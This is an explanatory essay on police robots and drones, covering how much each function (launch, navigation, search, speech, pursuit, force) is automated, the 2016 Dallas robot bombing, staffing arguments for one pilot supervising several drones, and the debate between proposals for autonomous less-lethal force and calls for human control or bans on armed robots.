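# The pressure to make police robots autonomous

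## What police robots do and who decides

Police robots are machines that officers send to look, speak or act where a person would otherwise have to go. They include flying drones and machines on wheels, tracks or legs. There is no settled legal definition, but Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari's *Regulating Police Robots* loosely defines a robot as a mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result. That definition covers both a bomb-disposal machine controlled by an officer and a patrol machine that finds its own way around an airport terminal. They differ in how much the officer decides and how much the software decides.

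### The machines

Officers drive bomb-disposal robots from a safe distance. The robots run on wheels or tracks and often have an arm. Joh noted in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that American police departments already owned hundreds of robots, most of them for bomb disposal. Officers also use similar machines against people who have barricaded themselves in. The WORLD magazine report *Policing robots make the rounds* describes a standoff at a motel in Lubbock, Texas, where a wheeled robot shot tear gas through a window. When the man inside jumped out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him until officers could arrest him.

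Indoor drones are small aircraft that an officer can fly through a building to see who and what is inside before anyone enters. The American company Skydio makes one, the R10. Thubron's *Police drones will respond to emergencies before officers in Detroit area* mentions it among the aircraft for a new police programme in Dearborn, Michigan.

Police call programmes like Dearborn's "drone as first responder" (DFR). The department keeps drones charged in fixed docks and sends one to an emergency call, usually before officers arrive. The drone streams live video to commanders and to the officers on their way. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018 from the roof of its police headquarters. Operators in a control room fly the drone and tell the officers what they see, and by the time Isaacs and colleagues wrote, the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls. The pilot in such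 a programme usually cannot see the aircraft, only the picture from its camera. Aviation regulators call this flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Singapore is developing a similar system of "drone boxes", in which staff at a central site control the aircraft over the 5G mobile network (Sun, 2026, *Singapore developing drones to be deployed across island for public safety*).

Other police robots patrol on the ground. In September 2021, HTX, Singapore's technology agency for public safety, announced a three-week trial of one named Xavier in a crowded town centre (HTX, 2021). Officers set the route beforehand, and the robot's sensors and software steered it around pedestrians and obstacles. Video-analysis software looked for smoking in prohibited places, illegal hawking, badly parked bicycles and, as this was during the pandemic, groups of more than five people. When the software detected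 one of these, the robot displayed a message and alerted a control centre, where officers could talk to the public through an intercom.

Xavier was a trial. Singapore's patrol robots on regular duty are at Changi Airport, where the police have run two in Terminal 4 since April 2023, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Patrol Robots in Action* (2023). A superintendent quoted in Digital Trends' *Police robots put on permanent patrol at Singapore airport* said they operate "autonomously alongside our officers". In a speech, *Police Workplan Seminar 2026*, the minister Tong (2026) promised patrol robots for more public spaces but admitted that they sometimes "get in the way". In September 2026 the same minister said that humanoid robots would work beside officers by 2028. The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* lists investigating blast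 sites as a possible police use.

The larger deployments of police robots on the ground seem to be in China, where the robots direct traffic. Wuhu, in Anhui province, had a humanoid in police uniform on a traffic island by January 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). Hangzhou deployed fifteen robots on 1 May. They are 1.88 metres tall, move on wheels and make the standard police arm signals in time with the lights. Their maker, SUPCON, counted nearly 50 in about eight cities by August and expected close to 200 by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The Hangzhou robots could watch only one direction at a crossing until a September upgrade let them turn to face the traffic.

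It is harder to say how much work the robots do. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) put the Hangzhou total at over 25,000 warnings in late June. SUPCON claimed more than 170,000 in August, and LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) gave a police figure of over 230,000 violations discouraged by late September. The steep rise between June and August suggests that the figures do not all count the same thing, and Reuters could not verify SUPCON's.

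### Autonomy belongs to functions

Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance and makes each decision. A machine is autonomous in a function, such as flying or launching, if it can carry out that function without a person deciding each time. The function has to be named because one robot can operate with different degrees of autonomy. Isaacs and colleagues observe that an operator might steer a robot by hand on one job, supervise while it navigates on another, and leave it to patrol unwatched on a third. Autonomy can also vary within a single job. The Chinese AnBot, which Joh describes, patrols by itself but grabs a person or uses its electric riot-control tool only when a remote operator gives the command.

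An ordinary emergency call shows where the splits fall. Suppose that at eleven at night someone reports a man smashing car windows behind a row of shops, and the police have a drone in a dock half a mile away. Between the call and the end of the incident there are seven functions that either a person or software might perform: launch, navigation, search, identification, speech to the public, pursuit and force. ("Software decides" means here only that the action follows from a program's output without anyone's approval.)

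Today a person usually decides whether a call about something like broken car windows merits sending a drone. People generally direct ground robots too. Hangzhou's traffic police dispatch theirs from a central platform, and Wuhu's robot goes to a given spot on command. Letting software decide when to launch a drone would be a fairly small technical step, since a dispatch system already holds the address and the type of call.

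Navigation is more automated. A remotely controlled robot may stop itself from hitting a wall when its driver steers at one, which Isaacs and colleagues call "assisted teleoperation". At the next level of autonomy, the operator chooses the destination and watches while the robot finds the way. Software for flying police drones along pre-set routes has existed for some years, though operators still control the aircraft in programmes like Chula Vista's. The patrol robots in Singapore and Hangzhou have no driver. SUPCON says that its robots move between set positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control.

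Once over the car park, the drone has to find the man. In a DFR programme, this mostly means a person watching live video. Patrol robots use software for more of the search. The K5, a patrol robot from the American company Knightscope, sends an alert if, for example, it detects somebody at night in a parking garage that should be empty. Company employees then check the footage and decide whether and how to respond, perhaps with a spoken warning or a call to the police.

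Identification means working out both what a person is doing and who they are. Some police robots carry face recognition or number-plate readers to establish who someone is, but a match to a suspect is normally a lead for an officer to check. In Hangzhou, software already classifies what people are doing, such as riding without a helmet or driving over the stop line, and issues the warning without an officer. SUPCON puts the system's accuracy at above 95 per cent. If that means up to one warning in twenty is wrong, as many as 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings the company reports would be mistaken. That error rate hardly matters for a polite reminder, but it would be intolerable if the next step were to use a Taser.

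Police robots can also be used to talk to people. In Dearborn, the plan is for officers to speak through a drone's loudspeaker, sometimes instead of sending a patrol car. In Hangzhou, the robots' speech is automated. A large language model (the type of software behind chatbots) answers questions about directions, and the robots also give warnings automatically. People's Daily Online describes one asking a rider in black to back up behind the line, which he did. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system files the case and sends it to a police warning centre. Software therefore decides when to speak and when to report, but *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) points out that enforcement stays with human officers.

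If the man runs, someone must decide whether to chase him, and something must keep him in view. Software can do the tracking, since camera drones that keep a moving person in frame have been on sale for years. A person still decides whether to give chase, and none of the patrol robots above pursues anyone on its own. Autonomous pursuit is not a new idea, however. In 2016, Joh cited a Pentagon request to contractors for a "Multi-Robot Pursuit System", in which packs of robots would search for and detect an uncooperative person. She treated it as a concept that the police would surely find useful.

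Practice is clearest in the use of force, partly because there are so few cases. Isaacs and colleagues call the use of force by police robots rare, and in the Lubbock arrest remote operators did the driving. Police abroad have fitted robots with less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray, which are meant to stop a person without killing but can still kill or maim. A vice-president of iRobot, a manufacturer that worked with the maker of the Taser, once said there was "no way" the company would let a robot use force on its own, but that was company policy and could change.

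### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about robots distinguish three positions for the human between remote control and full independence. For example, a police drone can be launched in response to a call in three ways. With a human in the loop, the dispatch software proposes sending the drone, which stays in its dock until a pilot approves. With a human on the loop, the drone takes off as soon as the call comes in, while a pilot watches and can recall it. With a human out of the loop, the drone takes off and no one can intervene in time.

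Whether a person can intervene in time depends on what the robot is doing. A pilot who looks up twenty seconds after an automatic launch can still turn the aircraft around, with little harm done. If the software fires a Taser, twenty seconds is too late, even with the same screen and stop button, so a pilot who is on the loop for the launch would in effect be out of it for the shot. Joh makes a related point about the military, where some decisions take fractions of a second and one operator may have to watch dozens of robots, so that the human role might shrink to a veto, "if at all".

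A robot or police programme as a whole therefore has no single place on this scale. On the call behind the shops, a pilot might be in the loop when she approves the launch, on the loop while she supervises the flight, and operating the machine by remote control when she talks to the man through the loudspeaker in her own words. People also use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. Joh herself uses "in the loop" for any degree of human involvement, which would include a pilot who only watches. A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore unclear unless it also specifies what that person can prevent.

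### Dallas, July 2016

The best-known use of force by a police robot involved no autonomy. On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an army veteran, opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas. He killed five officers and wounded nine other people, two of them civilians, in a gun battle of about 45 minutes, according to *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018). He then barricaded himself indoors and told police negotiators that he would kill more officers.

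When the talks failed, the police chief, David Brown, decided to end the standoff with a bomb. His officers attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a Remotec F-5, a robot built for bomb disposal. They sent the robot to where Johnson was and detonated the charge, which killed him. Brown told reporters the next morning that he had seen no alternative: "Other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger." According to Joh, it was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

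The F-5 could not make decisions. Brown chose to use lethal force, and his officers chose where the machine went and when the bomb exploded. Software decided none of the seven functions, so headlines saying that police used "a robot" to kill were true but somewhat misleading. *On Robot-delivered Bombs* (Scherer, 2016), an opinion piece from four days after the shootings, concluded that legal liability was the same as if the operator had placed the bomb by hand or a sniper had pulled a trigger. A grand jury later chose not to charge the officers, according to WORLD. Scherer's reasoning is persuasive for Dallas, but it depends entirely on a person having controlled every significant movement, so it would not apply to a machine whose software picked the target or the moment.

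Dallas police used lethal force with a robot that had no autonomy, which made robotic force something other departments could ask for. San Francisco briefly gave its police that permission in 2022, then reversed the decision after a public backlash. The police robots with the most autonomy today do not use force. Hangzhou's robots navigate, watch, classify what they detect and speak without a person deciding each time, but they carry no weapons and cannot arrest anyone.

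It is not yet clear whether the two will meet. Software already handles navigation in much ground patrol work and routine warnings in several Chinese cities. Launching drones looks like the next candidate for automation. Because police departments are short of staff and emergency calls overlap, they have reason to automate any function that requires one person per machine. Which of the seven functions will they hand to software under this pressure, and what will change for the officer in charge and the man behind the shops when they do?

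## The case for letting the machine do more

The strongest pressure to automate police drones comes from the shortage of officers, because a drone that needs its own pilot takes up another person. Supporters also argue that a machine can go into danger in an officer's place, and that it can act with restraint because it has no life to protect. They usually make these arguments together, but only the staffing argument depends on autonomy, since a person with a remote control can already get most of the other benefits.

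### A pilot for every drone

In February 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress, reported on the police shortage. *Law Enforcement Officer Recruitment and Retention* cites a 2024 survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, in which departments had on average about 91 per cent of their authorised officers. More than 70 per cent of respondents found recruitment harder than in 2019. Another survey found that hiring rose every year from 2020 to 2024, but total staffing fell. Resignations rose by 18 per cent between 2019 and 2024, though they had begun to fall in 2023. Departments often fill the gaps with overtime, which adds to burnout, according to several of the police associations that GAO interviewed.

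The shortage of officers means callers wait longer. In New Orleans, the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023. *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre funded by the US Justice Department, attributes such delays largely to falling staff numbers. A drone cannot arrest anyone, so it cannot replace the missing officers, but it can show police the scene while the caller waits for a car.

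A police drone still needs a pilot. Most programmes assign one remote pilot to one drone and one call, according to *Multi-Drone Operations*, which Charlton wrote for Skydio, where she works in public safety marketing. This fails when calls overlap, because a drone watching a barricaded house cannot also go to a burglary, however long its range. The department can install more docks, but if each dock needs another pilot, it soon runs out of people. Taking officers off patrol to fly leaves gaps there, civilian hires need training and supervision, and dispatchers already have a demanding job.

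Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, made the same case at a 2026 conference for police who run real-time crime centres, the control rooms where departments monitor cameras and calls. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), he said a department with 15 drone docks might just find 15 operators, but finding 44 would be far harder, and with 168 drones "You'd have a gymnasium full of people flying drones". He called staffing the number one barrier to starting a programme.

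### One pilot, four drones

Skydio's solution is to let software fly the drones while one person supervises up to four of them. Player and Stoltz (2026), who work on aviation regulation at Skydio, describe the system in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The pilot chooses a destination, and a program called Pathfinder plans a route around buildings and terrain. One screen shows all the drones on a map, with live video from each one in the air. The pilot can take manual control of any drone with a click, or order the whole fleet to pause, descend or return home. A drone that runs low on battery or loses its connection returns by itself. In the terms used so far, the drones navigate autonomously with a human on the loop.

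The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department won approval in September 2025 to have one pilot fly several drones at once, and Bry says more than 100 agencies now have permission. Charlton describes modest uses. A second drone might replace one whose battery is running down, watch the outside of a building while another looks inside, or, if the pilot has time, leave for a new call nearby. The extra drone is therefore often in transit or at an incident the pilot is already handling. The agencies do not expect one person to steer four drones through four emergencies.

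That matches the working day Joseph Russie, a lead pilot in Las Vegas, describes in Skydio's 2026 webinar *Inside LVMPD’s Multi-drone DFR Operations*. Russie and three civilian pilots cover 38 docked drones at 12 sites. He watches incoming calls on three systems, because one is sometimes faster than the others, and often launches before the dispatcher has broadcast the call. As he finishes one job, he sends that drone home and sends another to the next job. The software handles the return flight, which he calls "a huge stress reliever". In the first months of 2026 the programme made more than 9,700 flights, and Russie thought the number could easily double with twice the staff.

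His account supports the staffing argument but also shows that Bry's gymnasium is an exaggeration. Four pilots can cover 38 docks because most of the drones are docked at any given time. At the programme's rate of just over 2,000 flights a month, only one or two drones would be in the air on average, even if each flight lasted half an hour. Pilots run short when several calls come in together. Russie says at times all four are busy and nobody is free to watch for new calls. A department needs enough pilots for its busiest hours, but that may be far fewer than one per drone, even without software that lets each pilot supervise several drones.

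It is also unclear whether such software would leave Las Vegas with fewer pilots. In *Drone as First Responder*, Saggiomo, the programme's lieutenant, lists six police officers and ten civilians as pilots, plus two sergeants to supervise them. Russie would like 150 pilots and 100 docks. Since it takes at least four full-time people to keep one post staffed around the clock, 150 pilots would mean about 35 on duty at once, or roughly one for every three docks. That is close to the ratio Skydio advertises, but it would take nine times as many pilots as the department has now. The department, one of the most experienced users of multi-drone flight, seems to want it to answer more calls rather than to save on staff.

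Drones have saved patrol officers a fairly modest amount of time so far. According to Skydio, Las Vegas drones have helped on more than 6,000 calls this year and cleared more than 490 without a patrol officer, which is about one in twelve if both figures cover the same months. The cleared calls are mostly minor complaints, such as a man shouting outside a convenience store. The pilot flies over, sees that he has gone and tells the patrol supervisor, which frees an officer who would have driven there an hour later. The time saved on the other calls is harder to measure because officers still go, though the pilot may take over the radio traffic and watch the perimeter for them.

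### Who profits

Skydio has an obvious interest in greater autonomy. It sells the drones, docks and software, and helps departments apply for permission to use them. If one pilot can supervise four drones, a department can buy many more before it runs out of pilots. Much of the evidence also comes through Skydio. Charlton, who hosted the webinar with Russie, spent more than a decade with the Las Vegas police before joining the company. She says the software has kept drones apart more than 4,500 times with no reported failures, but that is the company's own count.

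Outside support often comes from people close to the industry. *One Operator, Multiple Drones* (McNabb, 2025) quotes Charles Werner, a retired chief who directs DRONERESPONDERS, a group for public safety drone users. Werner calls the move to several aircraft per pilot part of a "paradigm shift". McNabb runs a marketplace for drone services. Russie's testimony is more persuasive because it includes things a salesman might leave out. He says, for instance, that when the department first handed drones out widely, it led to a lot of crashes and airspace violations.

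Evidence about cost is missing. The Nevada Independent (2026) reports that Las Vegas police went from 345 drone deployments in May 2025 to 2,270 in April 2026, and that donated drones helped the programme grow. The department does not disclose the programme's cost or the details of its private funding, according to DroneXL (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether a drone and a share of a pilot's time are cheaper than an officer in a car. Donated drones also make a programme look like better value than it would be for a city that has to buy its own.

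### Sending the machine in first

The safety argument is easier to accept. If a drone reaches the car park behind the shops before the officers, it can show them whether the man smashing windows has a hammer or a gun, and whether he is alone. If he runs indoors, a small drone can go through the door first. Bry showed his audience a video of a suspect hitting one of Skydio's indoor drones and said it was better for him to beat up the drone than a person.

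Drones can also make it less urgent to catch someone. Russie says officers in Las Vegas used to chase suspects on foot and hurt themselves jumping over walls. Now they can surround the area while the drone keeps the suspect in view. Bry hopes to do the same for car chases with a winged drone, still in development, that would fly at about 100 miles an hour for 90 minutes. An officer who does not have to stay close to a fleeing driver can slow down, which is safer for everyone on the road.

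Better information may also keep police from using force. Sinclair contrasts two American cases. In Virginia, police used two drones while arresting an armed woman whom they would probably have shot without the drones. In Arizona, officers under obvious stress shot and killed Daniel Shaver, who turned out to be unarmed, when he failed to follow their orders exactly. Neither these two cases nor the Las Vegas figures for flights and arrests establish how often drones prevent shootings. But it is plausible that drones can prevent them, because officers who can see more from further away have less reason to guess.

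None of this requires the machine to decide anything. English makes the safety case entirely for remote control in *How teleoperated robotics will change patrol response*. English, an acting captain in Chula Vista who once managed its drone programme, imagines a school shooting in which an officer arrives with a humanoid robot in the passenger seat. A second officer, at the police station in goggles and sensor gear, steers the robot inside and disarms the gunman. No department has a robot that can do this, and the story leaves out everything that might go wrong. Still, the robot in the story keeps the officer away from the gunman while a person makes every decision, and English insists that robots should complement officers, not replace them.

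But remote control does not solve the staffing problem. English's scene needs one officer at the school and another in the control room. Sinclair says a remotely piloted robot does not save a "body", because it only moves one from the street to the office. He expects real savings on street patrol only when one support team can run several autonomous robots. Protecting officers and making up for a shortage of them are therefore reasons to buy different robots, though the same companies may sell both.

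### Nothing to fear

The most interesting argument for robotic police is that they might use less force. Kristian (2020) presents this argument in *Bad Cop, No Robot* before rejecting it. A robot would not shoot out of fear for its life, as a human officer might, and it could not step outside its programmed rules. Kristian's example is Philando Castile, whom officer Jeronimo Yanez shot dead during a traffic stop in 2016. A robot approaching Castile's car would not have shot him unless someone had programmed it to.

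Sinclair gives this a legal basis. American courts allow officers considerable latitude because they may have to make split-second decisions while in danger themselves. Neither a robot nor an operator miles away has a right of self-defence. That removes one of the main justifications for shooting, leaving the protection of other people and the capture of a dangerous suspect who is fleeing. Since an attack on it would only damage equipment, the robot can wait, give another warning or let the suspect come closer than an officer would dare.

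Sinclair also thinks that programmers could make a robot more disciplined than a frightened person. They could set it to do nothing unless every condition for using force was met. Its recordings could provide evidence when someone accused nearby human officers of abuse. He hopes that fixed criteria would reduce racial bias, though he cites warnings that programmers can build bias into software.

Much of this restraint comes from distance rather than autonomy. An officer who operates a robot from the station has no reason to fear for her life either, and her robot can record just as much as an autonomous one. Autonomy might add consistency, since software does not panic or lose its temper, but that helps only if the robot correctly perceives what is in front of it. A robot that follows the rules perfectly may still fire at a man because it has classified his phone as a gun. Castile's case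 strongly supports the claim that fear can be deadly, but we can't tell from it how often a robot would make other mistakes.

### Autonomous flight and autonomous force

Most supporters of automation want drones to fly themselves while people still make the decisions about suspects. Charlton writes that "Human judgment should remain at the center of the response". Bry describes the future operator as a mission manager who studies the video and talks to officers instead of steering, and neither of them asks for drones that use force.

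But software can take over a lot even if human judgment remains central. Bry demonstrated Shadow, a feature that follows a person or vehicle the operator has selected. He rated it about as good as a novice or intermediate pilot, and Skydio is training it to anticipate where a car will go next. The company is also connecting its drones to emergency call systems. Police1 lists the steps in the resulting response, from receiving the call to sending information back to officers, and mentions a human decision only at the end. Russie already launches immediately for some types of call, before he knows much about them. A department could let software handle those launches and still sincerely say that people make the important decisions.

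Sinclair belongs to a much smaller group that would allow some autonomous force. His 2018 proposal rests on the principle that the more autonomous a machine is, the less lethal it should be. He separates remotely piloted devices from semi-autonomous ones, which share the driving with a human controller but leave decisions about force to that person. His rules would permit the following:

| Device | Most force allowed | Who decides to use it |
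|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted, on patrol with an officer | Deadly force | The operator |
| Semi-autonomous, on patrol with an officer | Deadly force | The human controller |
| Autonomous, on patrol with an officer | Less-lethal weapons only | The machine |
| High-flying surveillance aircraft, whatever its autonomy | None | Nobody |

The human partner matters in the first three rows. Sinclair would not let robots patrol the streets alone, partly because policing depends on trust between officers and residents. He would let a robot work separately only on specific tasks, such as examining a crime scene, with a person there to supervise. He would also bar high-flying aircraft from using force, to keep police from copying the military's drone strikes.

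Sinclair applies the ordinary American test of whether force was objectively reasonable to devices that a person controls. Courts look at how serious the offence was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. Sinclair argues that an operator with good enough sensors and a fast enough connection could probably judge all three with help from the partner at the scene. He concedes that nobody will know for sure until a case arises.

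His permission for autonomous less-lethal force depends on the much bigger assumption that the machine can make decisions at the scene at least as well as a human patrol officer. He suggests biasing it towards inaction, limiting its weapons or letting its partner interrupt it. But he does not require the partner to approve each use of force, so the officer would be on the loop at best, and that offers little protection against a Taser.

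Sinclair would still bar autonomous robots from carrying weapons designed exclusively to kill, and he says nobody should program them to use deadly force. He does not claim that the law already forbids this, and he thinks courts might one day accept an autonomous killing if the machine had correctly identified a dangerous suspect who refused to stop. He considers that standard too permissive. He would instead ask whether the benefit to society outweighs the risk, and he thinks it will not until the technology is mature and the public accepts it.

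Under his rules, a robot on patrol with an officer could decide by itself to use a Taser on the man behind the shops. If an autonomous device wrongly used force, even a less-lethal kind, and killed or seriously injured someone, the police department would be strictly liable, meaning that it would have to pay compensation even if nobody had been negligent.

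## The case for keeping a human in command, and the case against armed robots

Few people who write about police robots would let one decide by itself to use a Taser, as Sinclair would. Some objectors accept police robots but want humans to make any decisions about people. Others oppose all force by robot, even when an officer steers the machine and presses the button. The Dallas bombing meets the first group's standard, because people made every decision, but not the second's.

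### Decisions about people

WTOP's *'2026 difference maker'* (2026) describes an emergency call in Fairfax County, Virginia, about a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping mall. A police drone arrived in 57 seconds. According to the police chief, its video showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing drivers, and officers downgraded the response.

The story makes drones look good, but it also shows what a person contributes. Officers had a report of an armed man, saw that it was wrong and changed their plans. Software might well learn to tell a stick from a bow, but deciding what a distressed man with a stick needs from the police is a different kind of problem. Whoever makes that decision should be able to explain it afterwards.

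Researchers at New York University's law school have turned this idea into detailed rules. Their template for legislation, the Policing Project's *Police Robots*, covers drones as well as ground robots and accepts that both can be valuable for public safety. One part of it, the Policing Project's *Accountability*, sets out which decisions should stay with people. For the call about the man behind the shops, the rules would work roughly like this:

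| Function | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Launch | A person decides, or approves what software proposes |
| Navigation | A person chooses where the robot goes; software may avoid obstacles and hazards |
| Search | The law specifies which data the robot may collect and which analysis software police may use |
| Identification | The same, with particular concern about software that identifies or tracks individuals |
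| Speech | A person holds any conversation and says who they are and which agency they work for |
| Pursuit | A person decides, because pursuit is a way of dealing with people |
| Force | None for now, even under remote control |

The entry for pursuit is an inference from the general rule that human operators decide how a robot interacts with people. A Las Vegas pilot who picks a destination and lets software fly the drone there would probably comply with the Policing Project's rules, although their only example of a navigation decision that software may make is avoiding obstacles and hazards. An automatic launch would not comply, even if a pilot could recall the drone, because the rules call for a human in the loop. Hangzhou's traffic robots would break the rule on speech because a language model answers people's questions. Their automatic warnings to riders are a borderline case, since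 the Policing Project exempts general announcements but has emergencies and hazards in mind.

The rules also make it possible to identify the person responsible. An audit log would automatically record the operator's commands, and police would disclose why they used the robot and how the incident ended. They would normally announce where patrol robots will go and why, so that residents can see whether some neighbourhoods get robots while others get officers.

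The weak point is that operators need only have "a reasonable degree of control". The Policing Project concedes that courts have probably not yet defined this phrase, and suggests that they look to research on how people work with computers and robots. Without a definition, a department could claim to comply even if its pilot approved every launch the software proposed and never properly reviewed them.

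Chesterfield County, Virginia, adopted a simpler policy for the DFR programme it launched in July 2026. According to WVTF's *Chesterfield County Police say new Drone First Responders won't be armed*, a human must always pilot the drones, and nobody may attach a firearm to them. "AI is still a thing in question right now," the police chief, Frank Carpenter, said. "We rely on our people." WTVR (2026) reports that, even with human pilots, he expects the drones to reach a scene in about 90 to 120 seconds from their docks on three school roofs.

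The meaning of "pilot" is less clear. Chesterfield's supplier is Skydio, and if the county uses the company's autonomous navigation, a person is in charge of every flight but does not necessarily steer. The promise of a pilot also adds little to federal requirements. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets Chesterfield police fly beyond visual line of sight under a *Certificate of Waiver* that already assumes a "remote pilot in command". The ban on firearms is a firmer commitment, but Carpenter was answering a question about guns, so the ban may not cover pepper spray. The county also wrote the policy itself, so it can presumably change it.

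Europol, the European Union's police agency, has no rule as definite as either of these. In *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a December 2025 report imagining policing in 2035, it warns that European drone regulations mainly address remotely piloted machines. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* quotes it as saying there are "no clear guidelines for autonomous operations, including fail-safes and human oversight requirements". Europol thinks this gap will make it harder to say who is accountable. It also wants police to consult the public and be open about what they use, because people have repeatedly distrusted police drones.

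Europol wants police to move beyond remote control. According to heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting*, Europol lists the limited autonomy of today's machines as one reason police cannot yet use them effectively. To Vima reports that Europol calls cooperation between humans and robots "critical" in work such as search and rescue, but thinks patrols and traffic duty could become automated. Europol therefore supports human oversight without specifying which decisions humans must keep.

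In *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025), Martim Brandão, a robotics lecturer at King's College London, says Europol worries about criminals hacking home robots but overlooks the possibility that police will do the same, and so neglects police accountability. To hold police accountable, the Policing Project wants outside officials to audit them and suggests letting people sue when a violation of the rules harms them.

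### Force without risk

The best-known argument against all use of force by robots comes from Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, feared that police would overuse armed robots but accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations. Stanley (2022), in *It’s Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, went further and called for the law to forbid all use of force by robots, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing" people.

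Stanley argues that robots make force easier to choose in cases that do not need it. To force a man out of a room, an officer normally has to go near him and may get hurt, which is a reason to wait or keep talking. Sending a robot removes that reason. Stanley describes emergencies like Dallas as the tip of a pyramid, with far more lesser confrontations below where police might want the same tool. Distance also makes mistakes more likely, because the operator sees less than someone at the scene and the connection may fail.

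Overuse would also be hard to correct. Stanley says that more than 98 per cent of police shootings since 2013 have led to no criminal charges against the officer. Many of those shootings may have been lawful, so the figure does not measure how often officers escape charges they deserve. But with charges so rare, fear of prosecution would probably do little to restrain officers who no longer feared injury.

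This argument is almost the reverse of the one that robots will be gentler because they have nothing to fear, but both could be right. Fear can make an officer shoot someone harmless, as in the Castile case, but it can also keep officers out of fights they could avoid. Removing the danger should therefore reduce the force police use out of panic and increase the force they use out of convenience. Panic matters most in encounters like traffic stops, where an officer may react within seconds. The known cases of force by robot are mostly standoffs, in which police have time to choose, so convenience is probably the bigger worry with the robots police have now.

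The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is more concerned with whom armed robots would be used against. It argues that police already overuse powerful new technology at protests and in heavily policed Black, Latino and immigrant communities. If so, those communities would suffer most from armed robots even if the total amount of force stayed the same. Police also come to use new technology in minor cases. EFF gives the example of "Stingrays", devices that imitate a phone mast to locate people's phones. They were originally meant for foreign battlefields and were brought to America in the name of fighting terrorism, but police used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

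Errors by face recognition and gunshot detectors already send armed officers after the wrong people. An officer who meets them in person has a chance to notice the mistake, but a robot operator watching on a laptop miles away has less information and perhaps less empathy. EFF wants a ban on armed police robots with no exceptions, even for a case like Dallas, because it thinks taking a tool away from police is much harder than stopping them from buying it.

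The Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium, rather than a permanent ban, on arming police robots, using them in ways likely to injure people, or using them to threaten anyone physically. The moratorium would cover less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones, for two reasons. American police lack effective oversight and often have legal protection from liability, which makes force by robot too risky at present. Researchers also know too little about how such force would affect people and their rights. Max Isaacs, who directs the group's technology work, does not rule out armed robots forever. "At least now, the evidence isn't there," he said in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*.

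Research might resolve the second reason within a few years. The Policing Project suggests a task force, including members of the communities most likely to face armed robots, to study the products, public opinion and possible safeguards. The first reason could last much longer, because no study can improve oversight of the police. The task force might propose removing legal immunity for reckless or negligent injuries, but legislators would have to agree. If they never did, the moratorium would in practice be a ban, so Isaacs's position may be closer to EFF's than the word "moratorium" suggests.

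### Evidence of overuse

The best evidence comes from Tasers, which police departments bought partly in the hope of shooting fewer people. In Chicago, only sergeants and field training officers had them until March 2010, when the department gave them to patrol officers too. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) used this change to estimate the weapons' effects. Taser use rose sharply and at first replaced little other force. After retraining, officers more often used Tasers in place of both more serious and milder force. Fewer police were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not change, and there was no evidence that police used their guns less. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) examined shootings and also found no decrease.

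The Chicago findings count against the expectation that a less-lethal robot would mainly replace gunfire. They also fit Stanley's warning that police are more likely to overuse less-lethal weapons because they think less is at stake. But the extra uses in Chicago may have been justified, and civilian injuries did not rise. The comparison with robots is also imperfect. An officer has to be within a few metres of someone to use a Taser, so the findings don't show what happens when the person using the weapon is out of danger. The change after retraining suggests that departments have some influence over what a new weapon replaces.

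Military drones are closer to police robots in that respect, because their pilots may be thousands of miles from the target. EFF points to the American government's growing reliance on drones and warns that wartime tools often come into domestic use. But frequent use is not necessarily overuse. To show that drones increased the use of force, one would need to know what the military would have done without them. It might have done nothing, sent soldiers on a raid or dropped a bigger bomb. Even if that were known, the finding would not easily apply to police, because soldiers may attack enemies who pose no immediate threat.

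Fortune (2023) calls remote-controlled robots an everyday tool for many of America's more than 18,000 police departments, yet the Policing Project says none has used one to kill since Dallas. This counts against Stanley's claim that remote tools make overuse "inevitable", at least for lethal force. But this record is a weak test, because the public outcry in San Francisco showed other departments what to expect if they asked for permission.

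Peaceful uses have spread more easily. Companies and police present robot dogs mainly as a way to scout hostage scenes and bring in food, but according to Stanley, Honolulu's police used theirs to scout homeless encampments. This clearly extended the machine's use from emergencies to everyday police work, but it involved no force, so we can't infer from it whether weapons would spread the same way.

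### Lives saved in standoffs

Supporters of armed robots reply that people will sometimes die if police cannot act from a distance. San Francisco's police made this argument in 2022 when they asked for permission to use robots for deadly force if lives were at risk. The department had more than a dozen working robots, none of them set up to kill, according to the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group that opposed the request.

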